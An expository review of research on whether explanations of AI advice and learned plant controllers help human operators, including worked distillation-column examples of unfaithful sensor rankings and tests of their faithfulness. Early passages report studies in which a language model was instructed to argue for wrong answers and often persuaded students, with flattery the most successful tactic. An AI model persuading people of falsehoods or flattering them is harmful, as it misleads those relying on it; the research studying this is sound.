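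*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with and without arguments. Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them from a language model that was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In an experiment with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of the students in conversation, but only 17% when it showed a single message naming the answer.

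However, the conversations included more than reasons, since the model could also reply to objections, and flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. The content of the arguments also mattered. On the earlier questions, among students who never learned the right answers, the model succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48% when arguing for a false one. Bare messages showed no such advantage for true answers.

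The claim that people are persuaded merely by being given a reason is still a conjecture. A proper test would compare a real explanation with an empty one of the same length. The car experiment supports a narrower claim, that explanations can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors.

### Whether people check

An explanation can help people catch an error only if they look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who got this test failed it. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

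Someone who failed the test may still have read the text and ignored its instruction to answer wrongly. The AI also agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so people had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent 46% less time on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, so even a quick look helped. Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and examined reading times only afterwards, so these results are suggestive at best.

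If operators behave in the same way, they will pay least attention to an explanation when the valve move looks right. They could then miss an unfaithful explanation of a correct action, but the harm would be limited because they would learn little from an explanation they hardly read. Operators are most likely to form a wrong mental model when they read unfaithful explanations carefully and believe them.

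Explanations can also reduce overreliance, which means following wrong advice, according to Spitzer and colleagues' summary of work by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, so an explanation has to make the advice easier to verify. This would fit the other results. People sorting buildings could open a description of each style, but they then had to compare it with the photograph feature by feature, and nobody could confirm a car's price by reading a paragraph about it.

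A display that ranks the sensors faithfully does save the operator time by showing which instrument to verify first, such as the analyser. If the ranking is unfaithful, the operator may check the tray thermometer instead, find it in perfect order and conclude that the controller is working from good data while the analyser keeps drifting. None of these experiments tested this, but it follows from what the display is for, and an unfaithful display would mislead careful operators more than careless ones.

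### What feedback corrects

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. On the first four questions, the language model argued either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one, and some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the model then persuaded students on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Answers revealed: model right so far | Answers revealed: model wrong so far | Answers withheld: model right so far | Answers withheld: model wrong so far |
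|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently answered correctly | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers relied much less on a model that had been wrong. When students didn't learn the answers, the model's record made no significant difference to their reliance on it. The first row compares two separate experiments, but the second comes from a single experiment that randomly assigned students to the conditions. Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure students followed a model they had just seen fail four times in a row.

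Students without feedback were somewhat aware of the problem. In the experiment with unsure students, they gave the model that was always wrong a higher rating for how often it was incorrect (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than the model that was always right (3.0), but they followed both equally often.

This feedback concerned the advice and taught the students nothing about how the model had reached an answer. The model wrote its arguments on request, so even the good ones didn't report that process. Similarly, laboratory analyses eventually show operators whether the product was pure, and so whether the valve moves were good, but not which reading led the controller to move the valve. When a controller acts correctly and the display gives an unfaithful reason, each good batch may even seem to confirm the reason. To correct that belief, somebody would have to change one reading at a time and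 let the operator see how the valve responds.

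## Operators taking over a plant from a learned controller

While a learned controller runs the plant, an operator can misunderstand it for months without harm, because it moves the valve the same way whatever the operator believes. To take over, the operator has to decide when to step in, which instruments to trust and where to set the valve, and a false belief about the controller can make any of these decisions wrong.

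### What the operator needs to know

An operator taking over a distillation column needs to know which readings the controller responds to, what it has been compensating for and what will happen when it stops controlling the column. The table shows how a false explanation of each could cause harm.

| What the operator needs to know | What the display wrongly suggests | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
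| Which reading moves the valve | The controller follows the tray temperature, when it follows the analyser and the analyser has drifted | The operator checks the thermometer, finds it healthy and takes over too late |
| Which reading moves the valve | The controller follows the tray temperature, when it follows the analyser and the thermometer has failed | The operator takes over needlessly |
| What the controller has been compensating for | The extra steam makes up for cold feed, when a heat exchanger is fouled | The operator cuts the steam as soon as the feed warms up, and nobody cleans the exchanger |
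| What happens when the controller lets go | The controller is hardly doing anything | The operator turns to another alarm while the column drifts |

A needless takeover is risky because the operator may not have run the column manually for years, and their skills may have faded, as Bainbridge warned.

Even a faithful attribution may not show what the controller has been compensating for. Suppose scale builds up in the exchanger that boils the liquid at the foot of the column, and over three months the controller moves the steam valve from 50% to 65% open to keep the tray on target. Its rule, $4C$, sets the change in the valve's opening, so when both readings are on target, the change is zero and so is every score on the display. The extra 15 points came from thousands of small moves, and the display correctly attributed each one to a small deviation in the analyser reading. It could not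 show the scale, because it ranks only instruments and no instrument measures scale. An operator who takes over and returns the valve to the 50% remembered from earlier years will give the column too little steam. A chart of the valve's position over the three months would be a better warning.

Operators also can't use the scores to predict what the column will do without the controller. The scores describe how the policy responds to readings, but the drift after a takeover depends on the column and on whether the valve stays where it is or moves to a preset position. Small scores are easy to misread as a sign that the controller matters little, because a tiny correction every minute may be all that keeps a liquid level from swinging.

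### The analyser goes out of service

In the invented column, the tray temperature $T$ and the analyser reading $C$ were always equal in training, and a positive value of either means the column needs more steam. Both now read 2, and the valve opens by 8. The display uses conditional Shapley values, so it gives each reading a score of 4. The operator infers from these scores that the rule is $2T + 2C$.

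A technician then isolates the analyser from the column for maintenance, and its reading stays at the last value, $C = 2$. Cold feed arrives and $T$ rises to 5. The operator expects a valve change of $2 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 = 14$, but the controller gives $4 \times 2 = 8$.

The difference between the rule the operator believes and the real one is

$$(2T + 2C) - 4C = 2(T - C)$$

The operator's prediction is correct whenever the two readings are equal, however large the disturbance, so the operator could have watched the valve through years of feed changes without seeing the wrong rule fail. Now that the readings differ by 3, the prediction is off by 6.

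Operators tend to take over when instruments disagree, because many of the events that prompt a takeover also cause disagreement. For example, an instrument fails, a technician takes one out of service, or an unusual feed changes the normal relationship between temperature and composition. When operators take over to install new software, the instruments may still agree, and the operators' false belief about the controller may do no harm.

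An operator who sees 8 instead of 14 might suspect a sticking valve and send someone to check it. Another might take over and add the missing 6 by hand. That would still be too little, because with a working analyser both readings would have been 5 and the controller would have opened the valve by 20. An operator who knew that the rule was $4C$ would realize immediately that the controller can't detect the cold tray.

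Leaving the controller on creates the opposite problem within minutes. The analyser reading stays at 2, so the valve opens by another 8 at every step while the column warms up.

| Tray temperature deviation, $T$ | Valve change the operator expects | Actual valve change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| −2 | 0 | 8 |
| −4 | −4 | 8 |

When $T$ falls past 2, the controller does exactly what the operator expects, which may look like a return to normal. The operator then waits for the moves to get smaller, but they stay at 8 until the valve is fully open.

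A display that recalculates its scores doesn't help. At $T = 5$ and $C = 2$, knowing only the temperature suggests that the analyser also reads 5 and that the valve will open by 20. Knowing only the analyser reading gives 8, as does knowing both. The conditional scores are therefore

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(20-0)+(8-8)\bigr] = 10, \qquad \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(8-0)+(8-20)\bigr] = -2$$

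These scores would reassure an operator who knows that the analyser is out of service. The controller seems to be following the healthy thermometer, so there seems to be no reason to take over. Marginal scores would be 0 for the temperature and 8 for the analyser, which would warn the operator that the controller is relying on the analyser.

This case is also easy because the operator knows which instrument is out of service. If the analyser had stuck on its own, the operator would first have to discover the fault.

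### Takeovers in a simulated formaldehyde plant

No known experiment has had people take over a plant from a learned controller after seeing a faithful or unfaithful explanation of the controller. The closest studies use a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) recruited 47 graduate students of chemical engineering. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to switch a nitrogen valve to manual and set it. In another, the nitrogen supply itself fails. In the hardest scenario, a temperature control fails, many alarms go off, and the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator repairs the fault.

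One group had on-screen procedures, and the other had these plus a panel of suggestions from two AI programs. A probabilistic model, built on expert knowledge, identified the likely cause of the problem and the relevant steps of the procedure. A reinforcement-learning policy then suggested an exact setting for the valve. If this setting fell outside the probabilistic model's range of sensible settings, the panel showed only the range.

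In the study by Abbas and colleagues, operators took over from conventional automatic control, and the learned policy advised them afterwards. The cause shown on the panel was a claim about the plant, not about how the policy had arrived at its setting. The study therefore didn't vary faithfulness, and a wrong cause on the panel would have been a mistake about the plant rather than an unfaithful explanation of the policy.

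The group with AI support reacted and recovered faster and kept closer to the settings in the procedures. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group scored lower on situational awareness (how well people understood what was going on), although the paper's abstract reports an increase. The reported increase may refer to a correlation: people who found the AI more explainable tended to have better awareness. Abbas and colleagues picked out correlations above 0.4 from a matrix of dozens of measures. With about 25 people who had seen the AI, a correlation that large occurs by chance about one time in twenty, so a few would be likely even if none of the measures were related.

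In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator with 92 people, mostly master's students, in four groups of 23. The first group had an unsorted alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI support as well. The researchers analysed data from 87 of the 92 people. The table compares the last two groups, with 21 people in each.

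| Scenario | What improved significantly with AI support | Difference in the share of people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | Reaction time, recovery time, number of alarms | None (p = 1) |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Reaction and recovery time, number of alarms, consequences for the plant | None (p = 1) |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | Only the rate of acknowledging alarms | Not significant (p = 0.176) |

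AI support made the two easier takeovers faster and led to better outcomes in one of them. It made little measurable difference in the hardest scenario, although groups of 21 people are too small to rule out a useful effect. Only sorting the alarms by priority significantly reduced failures during the alarm flood (p = 0.034), but this was one of 31 tests in that comparison.

I would discount two further results that favour AI support. Amazu and colleagues rate "overall performance" in the first two scenarios by how fast people recovered, so that result repeats the finding on speed. They measure accuracy as a squared error and replaced six missing values with zero, which counts as a perfect score. The two papers also seem to share participants, since Abbas and colleagues' two groups had the same kinds of support as Amazu and colleagues' last two. The papers therefore shouldn't count as independent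 confirmation of each other.

Everyone in the AI group got the same kind of advice, so this study didn't vary faithfulness either. Researchers could use its simulator for an experiment that does. A learned controller would regulate the tank pressure, two groups would see explanations of it that differ in faithfulness, and an instrument would then fail.

### Sensor rankings in a mine and a paper mill

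In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested rankings of sensor importance with working control-room operators, eight at a copper mine and six at a paper mill. A neural network forecast the copper concentration at the mine and the Kappa number, a measure of pulp quality, at the mill. A dashboard showed the forecast and how important each sensor was to it.

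Most operators didn't understand the importance scores at first glance. The scores did lead them to look at the top-ranked sensors first, as a ranking should when time is short. But operators who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor was a cause of the quantity being forecast. At the mill, some were confused that Kappa was an important input to a forecast of Kappa. Operators also sometimes read the bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts as limits the process should stay within. Zhang and colleagues conclude that importance scores alone were not enough.

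Another misunderstanding matters even more for a takeover. Most participants thought the model adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the process, when it only made forecasts. The researchers worry that this belief could make operators passive, since they may wait for the model to correct a problem.

This is the only study here with real operators, but they watched a forecast and didn't take over from a controller. Every operator saw the same kind of dashboard, with no deliberately false version, so the study didn't vary faithfulness. It shows that operators can draw false conclusions from importance scores that nobody has tampered with.

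The researchers' advice on building trust would make matters worse. They argue that trust grows when an explanation features the variables that operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations". For a controller, this would mean displaying the tray temperature because operators expect to see it. In the steam-valve example, that display keeps the operator from taking over.

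### Telling people about a weakness

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people controlled a changing system with the help of an AI. One group learned about a specific weakness of the AI, including where errors could occur, and another group didn't. The second experiment used a more demanding task and added a group that worked without the AI.

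People who knew about the weakness performed better, particularly when the AI made a mistake. Knowing about it did not affect their trust once they had worked with the AI. In the more demanding experiment, people with AI support also did better than those without it.

This is the most encouraging result for explanations at takeover, because the benefit was greatest when the system was wrong. But the explanation was an instruction about a known weakness, not the output of an attribution method, and no group received a false explanation, so the experiments didn't vary faithfulness. A comparable instruction for the column would be that the valve keeps opening if the analyser stops at a positive value. An engineer could write that only after discovering that the controller follows the analyser, which conditional Shapley values would not have revealed.

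### A compressed-air controller and its explanations

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, explain a controller much closer to the invented column example than any Atari policy is. It controls three compressors that supply air to a tool factory. They trained it with proximal policy optimization in a simulator based on two weeks of factory measurements. On one representative day of recorded demand, it kept the pressure lower than the factory's own controller did and used about 4% less energy. Its inputs are the pressure, a forecast of demand over the next 5 to 25 seconds and the current load on each compressor.

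They examined the policy in three ways. In the first, they held the pressure at each of five levels in turn and raised the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, the policy asked for more air as the forecast rose, as an engineer would hope. These sweeps show the policy's response directly, without an attribution method that might distort it. But four of the five pressures were at or above the 8-bar limit, so the sweeps cover little of normal operation.

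The second method averaged the size of the gradients over 800 random states. The third calculated SHAP values for 120 states, using 1,024 others as the background. Both methods ranked pressure first for every trained version of the controller, usually followed by the first forecast value. Bezold and colleagues call the agreement between the methods "robust evidence" that these inputs govern the policy. They also stress that the ranking makes physical sense.

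Neither argument tests whether the explanations are faithful. As with the grinding rolls, agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. Physical sense is a standard for judging the policy rather than the explanation, since a faithful explanation of a bad policy would not make physical sense.

Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to a version of the controller trained for only five rounds. SHAP ranked the load on the first compressor above every other input, and they describe this ranking as incorrect. But a policy with so little training may depend on that load, in which case SHAP was right. They could have checked by changing the load while holding the other inputs fixed.

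The comparison is weak evidence in SHAP's favour. The scores changed when the weights did, as a randomization test requires, but a single comparison of rankings of only seven inputs could easily come out this way by chance.

The two methods disagreed about the fully trained version of the same controller. SHAP ranked the first compressor's load above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast value above all three loads. Both could be right, since a gradient measures the effect of only tiny changes in a reading and SHAP measures the effect of much larger ones. Another sweep could have shown which input changes the compressors' output more over its normal range, which is what an operator would want to know.

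The SHAP values also explain the sum of the commands to all the compressors, but an operator who takes over has to set each compressor separately. Suppose a reading makes the policy move 0.3 units of load from the first compressor to the second. Its contributions of −0.3 and +0.3 add up to zero, so the display would show that the reading has no effect. This may be one reason the compressor loads mostly scored low, and Bezold and colleagues say that the role of these inputs needs more study.

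The network also contains a long short-term memory unit, which carries information from earlier steps, so the same readings can lead to different commands after different histories. The scores cover only the present readings and the forecast. If the policy had spent a week compensating for a slow air leak, some of the evidence of the leak might be in that memory, and the scores would omit it.

One of their checks comes close to testing faithfulness. They varied the demand alone, then the pressure alone, and recalculated the SHAP values at each step. The scores of the varied input changed while those of the others stayed small. A faithful method should behave this way, so the result counts in SHAP's favour. But the test is easy, because attribution methods differ most when inputs change together. No operators took part in the study, so it can't show what they would do with these scores when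 taking over the plant.

### Whether anyone looks at the display

An operator who doesn't look at an explanation during an emergency can't be misled by it then. Some observations from the formaldehyde simulator support this objection. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions, and several didn't notice a suggestion straight away. Some tried to follow both, thought they saw a conflict and stopped using the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none managed to.

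But other participants used the AI mainly when they had too little time to work through the procedure, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Similarly, eye-tracking in the study by Abbas and colleagues showed that people with AI support looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures during a critical alarm. *Lessons Learnt* doesn't report how many participants reacted each way, so we can't tell from it which reaction is more common. Its observations also concern advice about what to do. A hurried operator might well skip a ranking of sensors, which contains no such advice.

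Even so, skipping the display during the takeover wouldn't remove a belief the operator already holds. At a plant like Yokkaichi, people work beside the controller for years and could study its explanations on quiet shifts or in training. An operator who learned from them that the valve responds equally to both instruments would still expect 14 in an emergency with the screen switched off. Nobody has tested this in a control room. The nearest evidence comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who found that people who saw false explanations later gave worse descriptions of building styles, a very different task from operating a steam valve.

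Some takeovers are unhurried. When a technician isolates an analyser for planned maintenance, the operator usually has time to look at the display and decide whether to leave the controller running.

### Whether a flawed explanation beats none

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations improved performance, and points out that people find it hard to check an opaque prediction against their own knowledge. Every real explanation method makes some errors, so this result suggests that explanations needn't be perfect to help. A flawed explanation of a controller might therefore be better than none, but an overall benefit from explanations doesn't show that the false ones helped.

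A simple calculation shows when a flawed ranking would help. Suppose one of twelve instruments has failed and is misleading the controller. An operator with no idea which one it is would have to check 6.5 instruments on average before finding it. Now suppose a display puts the right instrument first 40% of the time, and after a wrong suggestion the operator checks the other eleven in random order. The average becomes

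$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 7 = 4.6$$

A display that is usually wrong still shortens the search if its first suggestion is right more than one time in twelve, which is the rate for a random guess.

The calculation assumes that the operator keeps looking after finding that the first instrument works. An operator who stops there, concluding that the controller has good data, will miss the fault 60% of the time. Without a display, no instrument is marked as the first suspect, so the operator can't be misled by finding that it works. The operators at the mine and the mill did use the scores to decide which sensors to check first, but the study doesn't show whether they would have stopped if those sensors had been working.

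The 40% also probably varies with conditions. In the steam-valve example, the display gives both instruments equal scores while they agree and puts the wrong one first as soon as the analyser is out of service. Averaged over a year, such a display might seem slightly better than nothing, but it would be wrong in nearly every takeover caused by a stuck analyser. Experienced operators already know which instruments tend to fail, so a display helps them only if it does better than their own first guess.

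## What would justify showing an explanation to an operator

A sensor ranking is worth showing to an operator only if it is better than an experienced operator's first guess, and engineers need to know this before an instrument fails. Researchers disagree about whether better attributions could meet this standard or operators need something else.

### Leaving attributions to engineers

Atrey and colleagues would use attributions only to generate hypotheses. On a plant, an engineer might see the analyser at the top of an attribution ranking, test whether the valve responds to it, and tell the operators the result without showing them the ranking.

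Some hypotheses can be rejected without any intervention. Atrey and colleagues point out that if two quantities are unrelated in ordinary play, one probably doesn't cause the other. This inference is riskier on a plant, where a controller can hold a temperature so steady that there is hardly any variation to correlate with the valve, even though the valve constantly responds to the temperature.

The main objection is that a plant engineer hardly needs the hypotheses. A saliency map narrows the search among thousands of pixels, but an engineer with twelve sensors can vary each in turn. Operators would also have no help with a fault that no engineer had thought of. Still, a tested instruction can be valuable, as it was for people in Rieger and colleagues' control task who knew the AI's weakness in advance.

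### Stating the target and how inputs are removed

Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier attributions were ambiguous or misleading because researchers often didn't specify what they were explaining. Their framework, SVERL, requires researchers to state what they are explaining (the action, the outcome or the value estimate) and to give a rule for how the policy acts when readings are missing.

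They use tic-tac-toe to show why it matters what the scores explain. A program plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is zero from every state. In one position, the program will lose unless it marks the bottom-centre square. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares, which create the threat, but the value-estimate scores are all zero because no square changes the expected result. Similarly, a plant controller that nearly always keeps its product on target has almost the same expected return in most states, so a display of value-estimate scores could be nearly blank even when one wrong valve move would spoil the product.

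However, precisely defined scores may not answer the operator's question. SVERL normally uses conditional sampling, which gives the tray temperature half the credit for the invented column's valve moves. It can also use marginal sampling, which avoids this error.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that FastSVERL, a fast approximation method, can recover exact behaviour scores if its networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible fit. The proof covers only states that the policy has some probability of visiting, so it doesn't cover the scores for a stuck analyser if the analyser never stuck while the policy was generating those states.

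### Using a policy that people can read

Cynthia Rudin's answer is the title of her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Delfosse and colleagues built policies of this kind for Atari games:

1. An object extractor lists the objects in each frame, with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into quantities that people can name, such as the distance between two objects.
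3. A small neural network learns to play from these quantities.
4. An algorithm called VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

In a skiing game, for example, a person can follow the tree and see that it steers right because the signed distance from the skier to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

The Pong tree was readable but still relied on the opponent's paddle. The researchers could see this in the tree and corrected it by removing the opponent from the list of objects.

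On nine games, the trees did at least as well as ordinary deep networks, but they had human help. The researchers removed irrelevant quantities by hand and added rewards in some games. With an extra reward, the tree for the skiing game reached human scores, while the deep network and the unaided tree did worse than random play. The method also assumes a nearly perfect object extractor, which in these experiments read the objects from the game's memory. Someone has to choose the formulas too, and without the relations between objects, the trees did worse in six of the nine games.

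A distillation column doesn't need an object extractor, since its instruments already report named quantities. Choosing the formulas is harder. A tree compares one quantity at a time with a threshold, so it can't easily detect that two instruments disagree unless an engineer has supplied the difference between their readings. A tree's output is also limited to a fixed set of moves, so approximating a valve's continuous movement takes either coarse steps or a large tree. The controller at Yokkaichi makes valve moves that surprise experienced staff, and nobody has shown that a tree small enough to read could reproduce them.

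The tree must also control the valve. If the original network keeps control and the screen shows the tree, the tree is still a post-hoc explanation.

### STACHE: an exact search for the smallest change

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a single action by finding its *robustness region*, the connected set of similar states where the policy takes the same action, and its *minimal counterfactuals*, the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. It does this without scores or a simplified model.

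The user first describes the state by a set of variables, each a number or a category. The distance between two states is

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in K} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

where $N$ contains the numerical variables and $K$ the categories. Each category that differs therefore adds one. States that are one unit apart are neighbours.

The program starts at the current state and computes the policy's action in each neighbouring state. If the action is the same, the program adds the neighbour to the region and checks its neighbours in turn. If the action is different, the program records a counterfactual and doesn't search beyond it. At the end, it keeps the counterfactuals nearest to the starting state.

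When every combination of values is allowed, this search always finds the smallest change. On a shortest path to the nearest counterfactual, every earlier state is closer to the start. The policy must take the original action in all of those states, since otherwise one of them would be the nearest counterfactual, so the search continues along the path until it reaches the counterfactual. The answers are also faithful, because the program gets each action from the policy itself.

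Elashkin and Grumberg tried the method on a taxi game. When a fully trained policy picked up a passenger, the region had only three states, which differed in the destination, because moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. When the same policy drove south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states. A small region can therefore mean that the policy is appropriately precise rather than fragile.

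We can apply the search to the invented column by rounding both deviations to whole units from −5 to 5 and classifying each valve move as opening, holding or closing. At $T = C = 2$, all three candidate rules open the valve.

| Rule the policy learned | States in the region | Size of the region | Nearest states where the valve stops opening ($T$, $C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4C$ | $C$ is at least 1 | 55 | (2, 0) |
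| $2T + 2C$ | $T + C$ is at least 1 | 55 | (2, −2), (1, −1), (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−2, 2) |
| $4T$ | $T$ is at least 1 | 55 | (0, 2) |

The region is the same size in each row, but the counterfactuals distinguish the rules. They can do this because the search includes states the column might never reach in normal operation, such as those where the instruments give conflicting readings.

STACHE requires a deterministic policy with discrete states and actions. Rounding twelve readings to 11 levels each gives about three trillion combinations, too many for a full search. A shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. It would need at most 2,625 queries if the nearest change were three steps away and 16,641 if it were four, which is manageable for a small network. But it is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactuals only among the rounded values, and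 the policy may act differently between them. Which change is smallest can also depend on how the engineer puts degrees and bars on a common scale.

### Learned causal reductions: explaining success and failure

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain why a policy does well in some runs and badly in others. They run the trained policy many times, adding a small random shift to each action before it takes effect, and record the states, actions and rewards.

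They then learn two functions. One condenses all the states and actions of a run into a single number, $Z$. The other condenses the shifts into a single intervention on $Z$. A simple model connects $Z$ with the run's total reward, $Y$:

$$Y = \alpha Z + W$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect and $W$ is random noise. Training adjusts the functions and the model so that the simple model responds to the condensed shifts in nearly the same way as the real runs respond to the original shifts. To keep $Z$ readable, its function adds up a separate contribution from each variable at each time step, and people can view these contributions as heat maps.

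In a task that required swinging a pendulum upright, the heat maps showed that one policy earned more reward when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The average rewards from the two starting sides confirmed this. In simulated robot table tennis, the maps associated low rewards with swinging the arm forward too early and with balls that bounced close to the net. The positions of the missed balls were consistent with what the maps showed about which balls were hard to hit.

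Kekić and colleagues prove that if a perfect reduction exists, it is unique apart from its scale and an added constant. The proof assumes that noise is added to each variable, that $Z$ affects the reward and that the noise meets a technical condition. It doesn't guarantee that a perfect reduction exists for a given controller or cover approximate reductions. In tests on ten artificial systems with known answers, training found the right reduction.

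Random shifts suit a valve that moves continuously, so in this respect the method fits a plant better than STACHE does. But the method needs many runs, which would probably have to come from a simulator. Its heat maps measure time from the start of a run, while a column may operate for months without a natural starting point. Engineers could instead study start-ups or changes of feed.

However, the method can't show which instrument the valve responds to. In the invented column, moving the valve warms or cools the column, and both instruments register the change. Their readings stay equal in every run, so all three candidate rules produce the same valve moves and get the same explanation. An operator might learn when a wrong valve move does the most harm, which is useful in a takeover, but not which instrument to check.

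### Checking one claim on a simulator

Suppose a display shows the explanation "The valve is following the analyser." An engineer can turn this into a testable prediction. If only the analyser reading rises by half a unit, the valve's next move should increase by 2, and if only the tray temperature rises by half a unit, the move should stay the same. The engineer also sets the largest acceptable error in advance, for example 0.2.

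The engineer then takes many normal states from the simulator and runs a copy of the policy on each, first with the original readings and then with altered ones. The alterations raise the analyser reading, the tray temperature, or both. The tray temperature is the obvious second reading to test here, but on a real plant the engineer would pick the readings that correlate most strongly with the named sensor in the operating record.

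Finally, the engineer repeats the test in abnormal states, for example with the analyser stuck at 2 while cold feed has pushed the tray temperature's deviation to 5. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the three candidate rules. It also includes the cautious policy, which moves the valve by $4C$ if the readings are within one unit of each other and otherwise holds it still.

| Rule the controller follows | Test states | Only the analyser raised | Only the tray temperature raised | Both raised |
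|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4C$ | Normal and stuck analyser | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $2T + 2C$ | Normal and stuck analyser | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| $4T$ | Normal and stuck analyser | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cautious policy | Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cautious policy | Stuck analyser | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Changing one reading at a time shows that the display is right about $4C$ and wrong about the other two candidate rules. If 95% of the test changes moved both readings together, as ordinary disturbances do, a false claim would still score 95%. The engineer should therefore report a separate score for each kind of change.

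The cautious policy passes every test in normal running, but the display is wrong about that policy when the analyser is stuck. The prediction that the tray temperature has no effect is still correct, but only because the valve isn't responding to anything.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A claim that is false in 3% of states would still pass all 100 randomly chosen tests about one time in twenty.

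The abnormal states also have to resemble real faults. Ralinirina and colleagues tested the stability of explanations by adding random noise to the inputs, but they concede that a drought is not a random perturbation of rainfall. For the same reason, random noise on all twelve instruments is a poor substitute for one stuck analyser.

Errors in the simulator don't distort the policy's first move, but they affect which states the engineer tests. If the simulator can't represent foaming or a fouled heat exchanger, the engineer won't test the display under those conditions. A controller trained on the same simulator won't have been trained on them either, so the test would omit some of the conditions in which the controller is least predictable. Engineers can add some of these conditions to the test by feeding the policy recorded readings from past faults on the real plant.

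### Showing the display in abnormal states

The cautious policy shows why a perfect score in normal running justifies using a display only in normal running. Before operators rely on a display in a takeover, it should also pass tests under the kinds of fault likely to cause one.

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) summarize a policy as a graph of grouped states, with estimates of future reward and of the risk of breaking a safety rule. They report an error below 33.5% in the risk estimates, even when an adversary attacked the policy. An estimate that is off by a third might serve as a rough warning, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a valve setting. Adversarial attacks also differ from instrument faults, so a plant would need its own tests.

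In one user study, summaries of the whole policy gave people clearer insight in high-risk situations than explanations of single decisions did. An operator could study such a summary during a quiet shift but would have little time for it during an alarm.

One precaution is to hide the ranking whenever the readings fall outside the range that engineers have tested. If they tested differences of up to half a unit between the two instruments, the ranking would disappear when the difference grew larger. But if the analyser stuck at a plausible value, the ranking would stay visible until the column's temperature changed. Until then, it would still be true that the controller makes the valve follow the analyser, but the analyser's reading would be unreliable.

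Hiding the ranking leaves the operator without an explanation just when one might help. A better option may be to test a copy of the policy live, on the present readings. The plant's computer could raise and lower each of the twelve readings in turn and show how the copy's next valve move changes. This takes 25 runs, including one with the unaltered readings, and doesn't depend on earlier tests in similar states. If the controller uses past readings, the copy needs the same memory. Changing one reading at a time can still miss overlapping causes.

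With the analyser stuck at 2 and the tray temperature at 5, half-unit changes to either reading would have no effect on the cautious policy. The screen would show that the valve responds to neither instrument, so an operator could see that the controller was no longer correcting the column. Nobody appears to have tested whether operators under pressure would read the screen that way.
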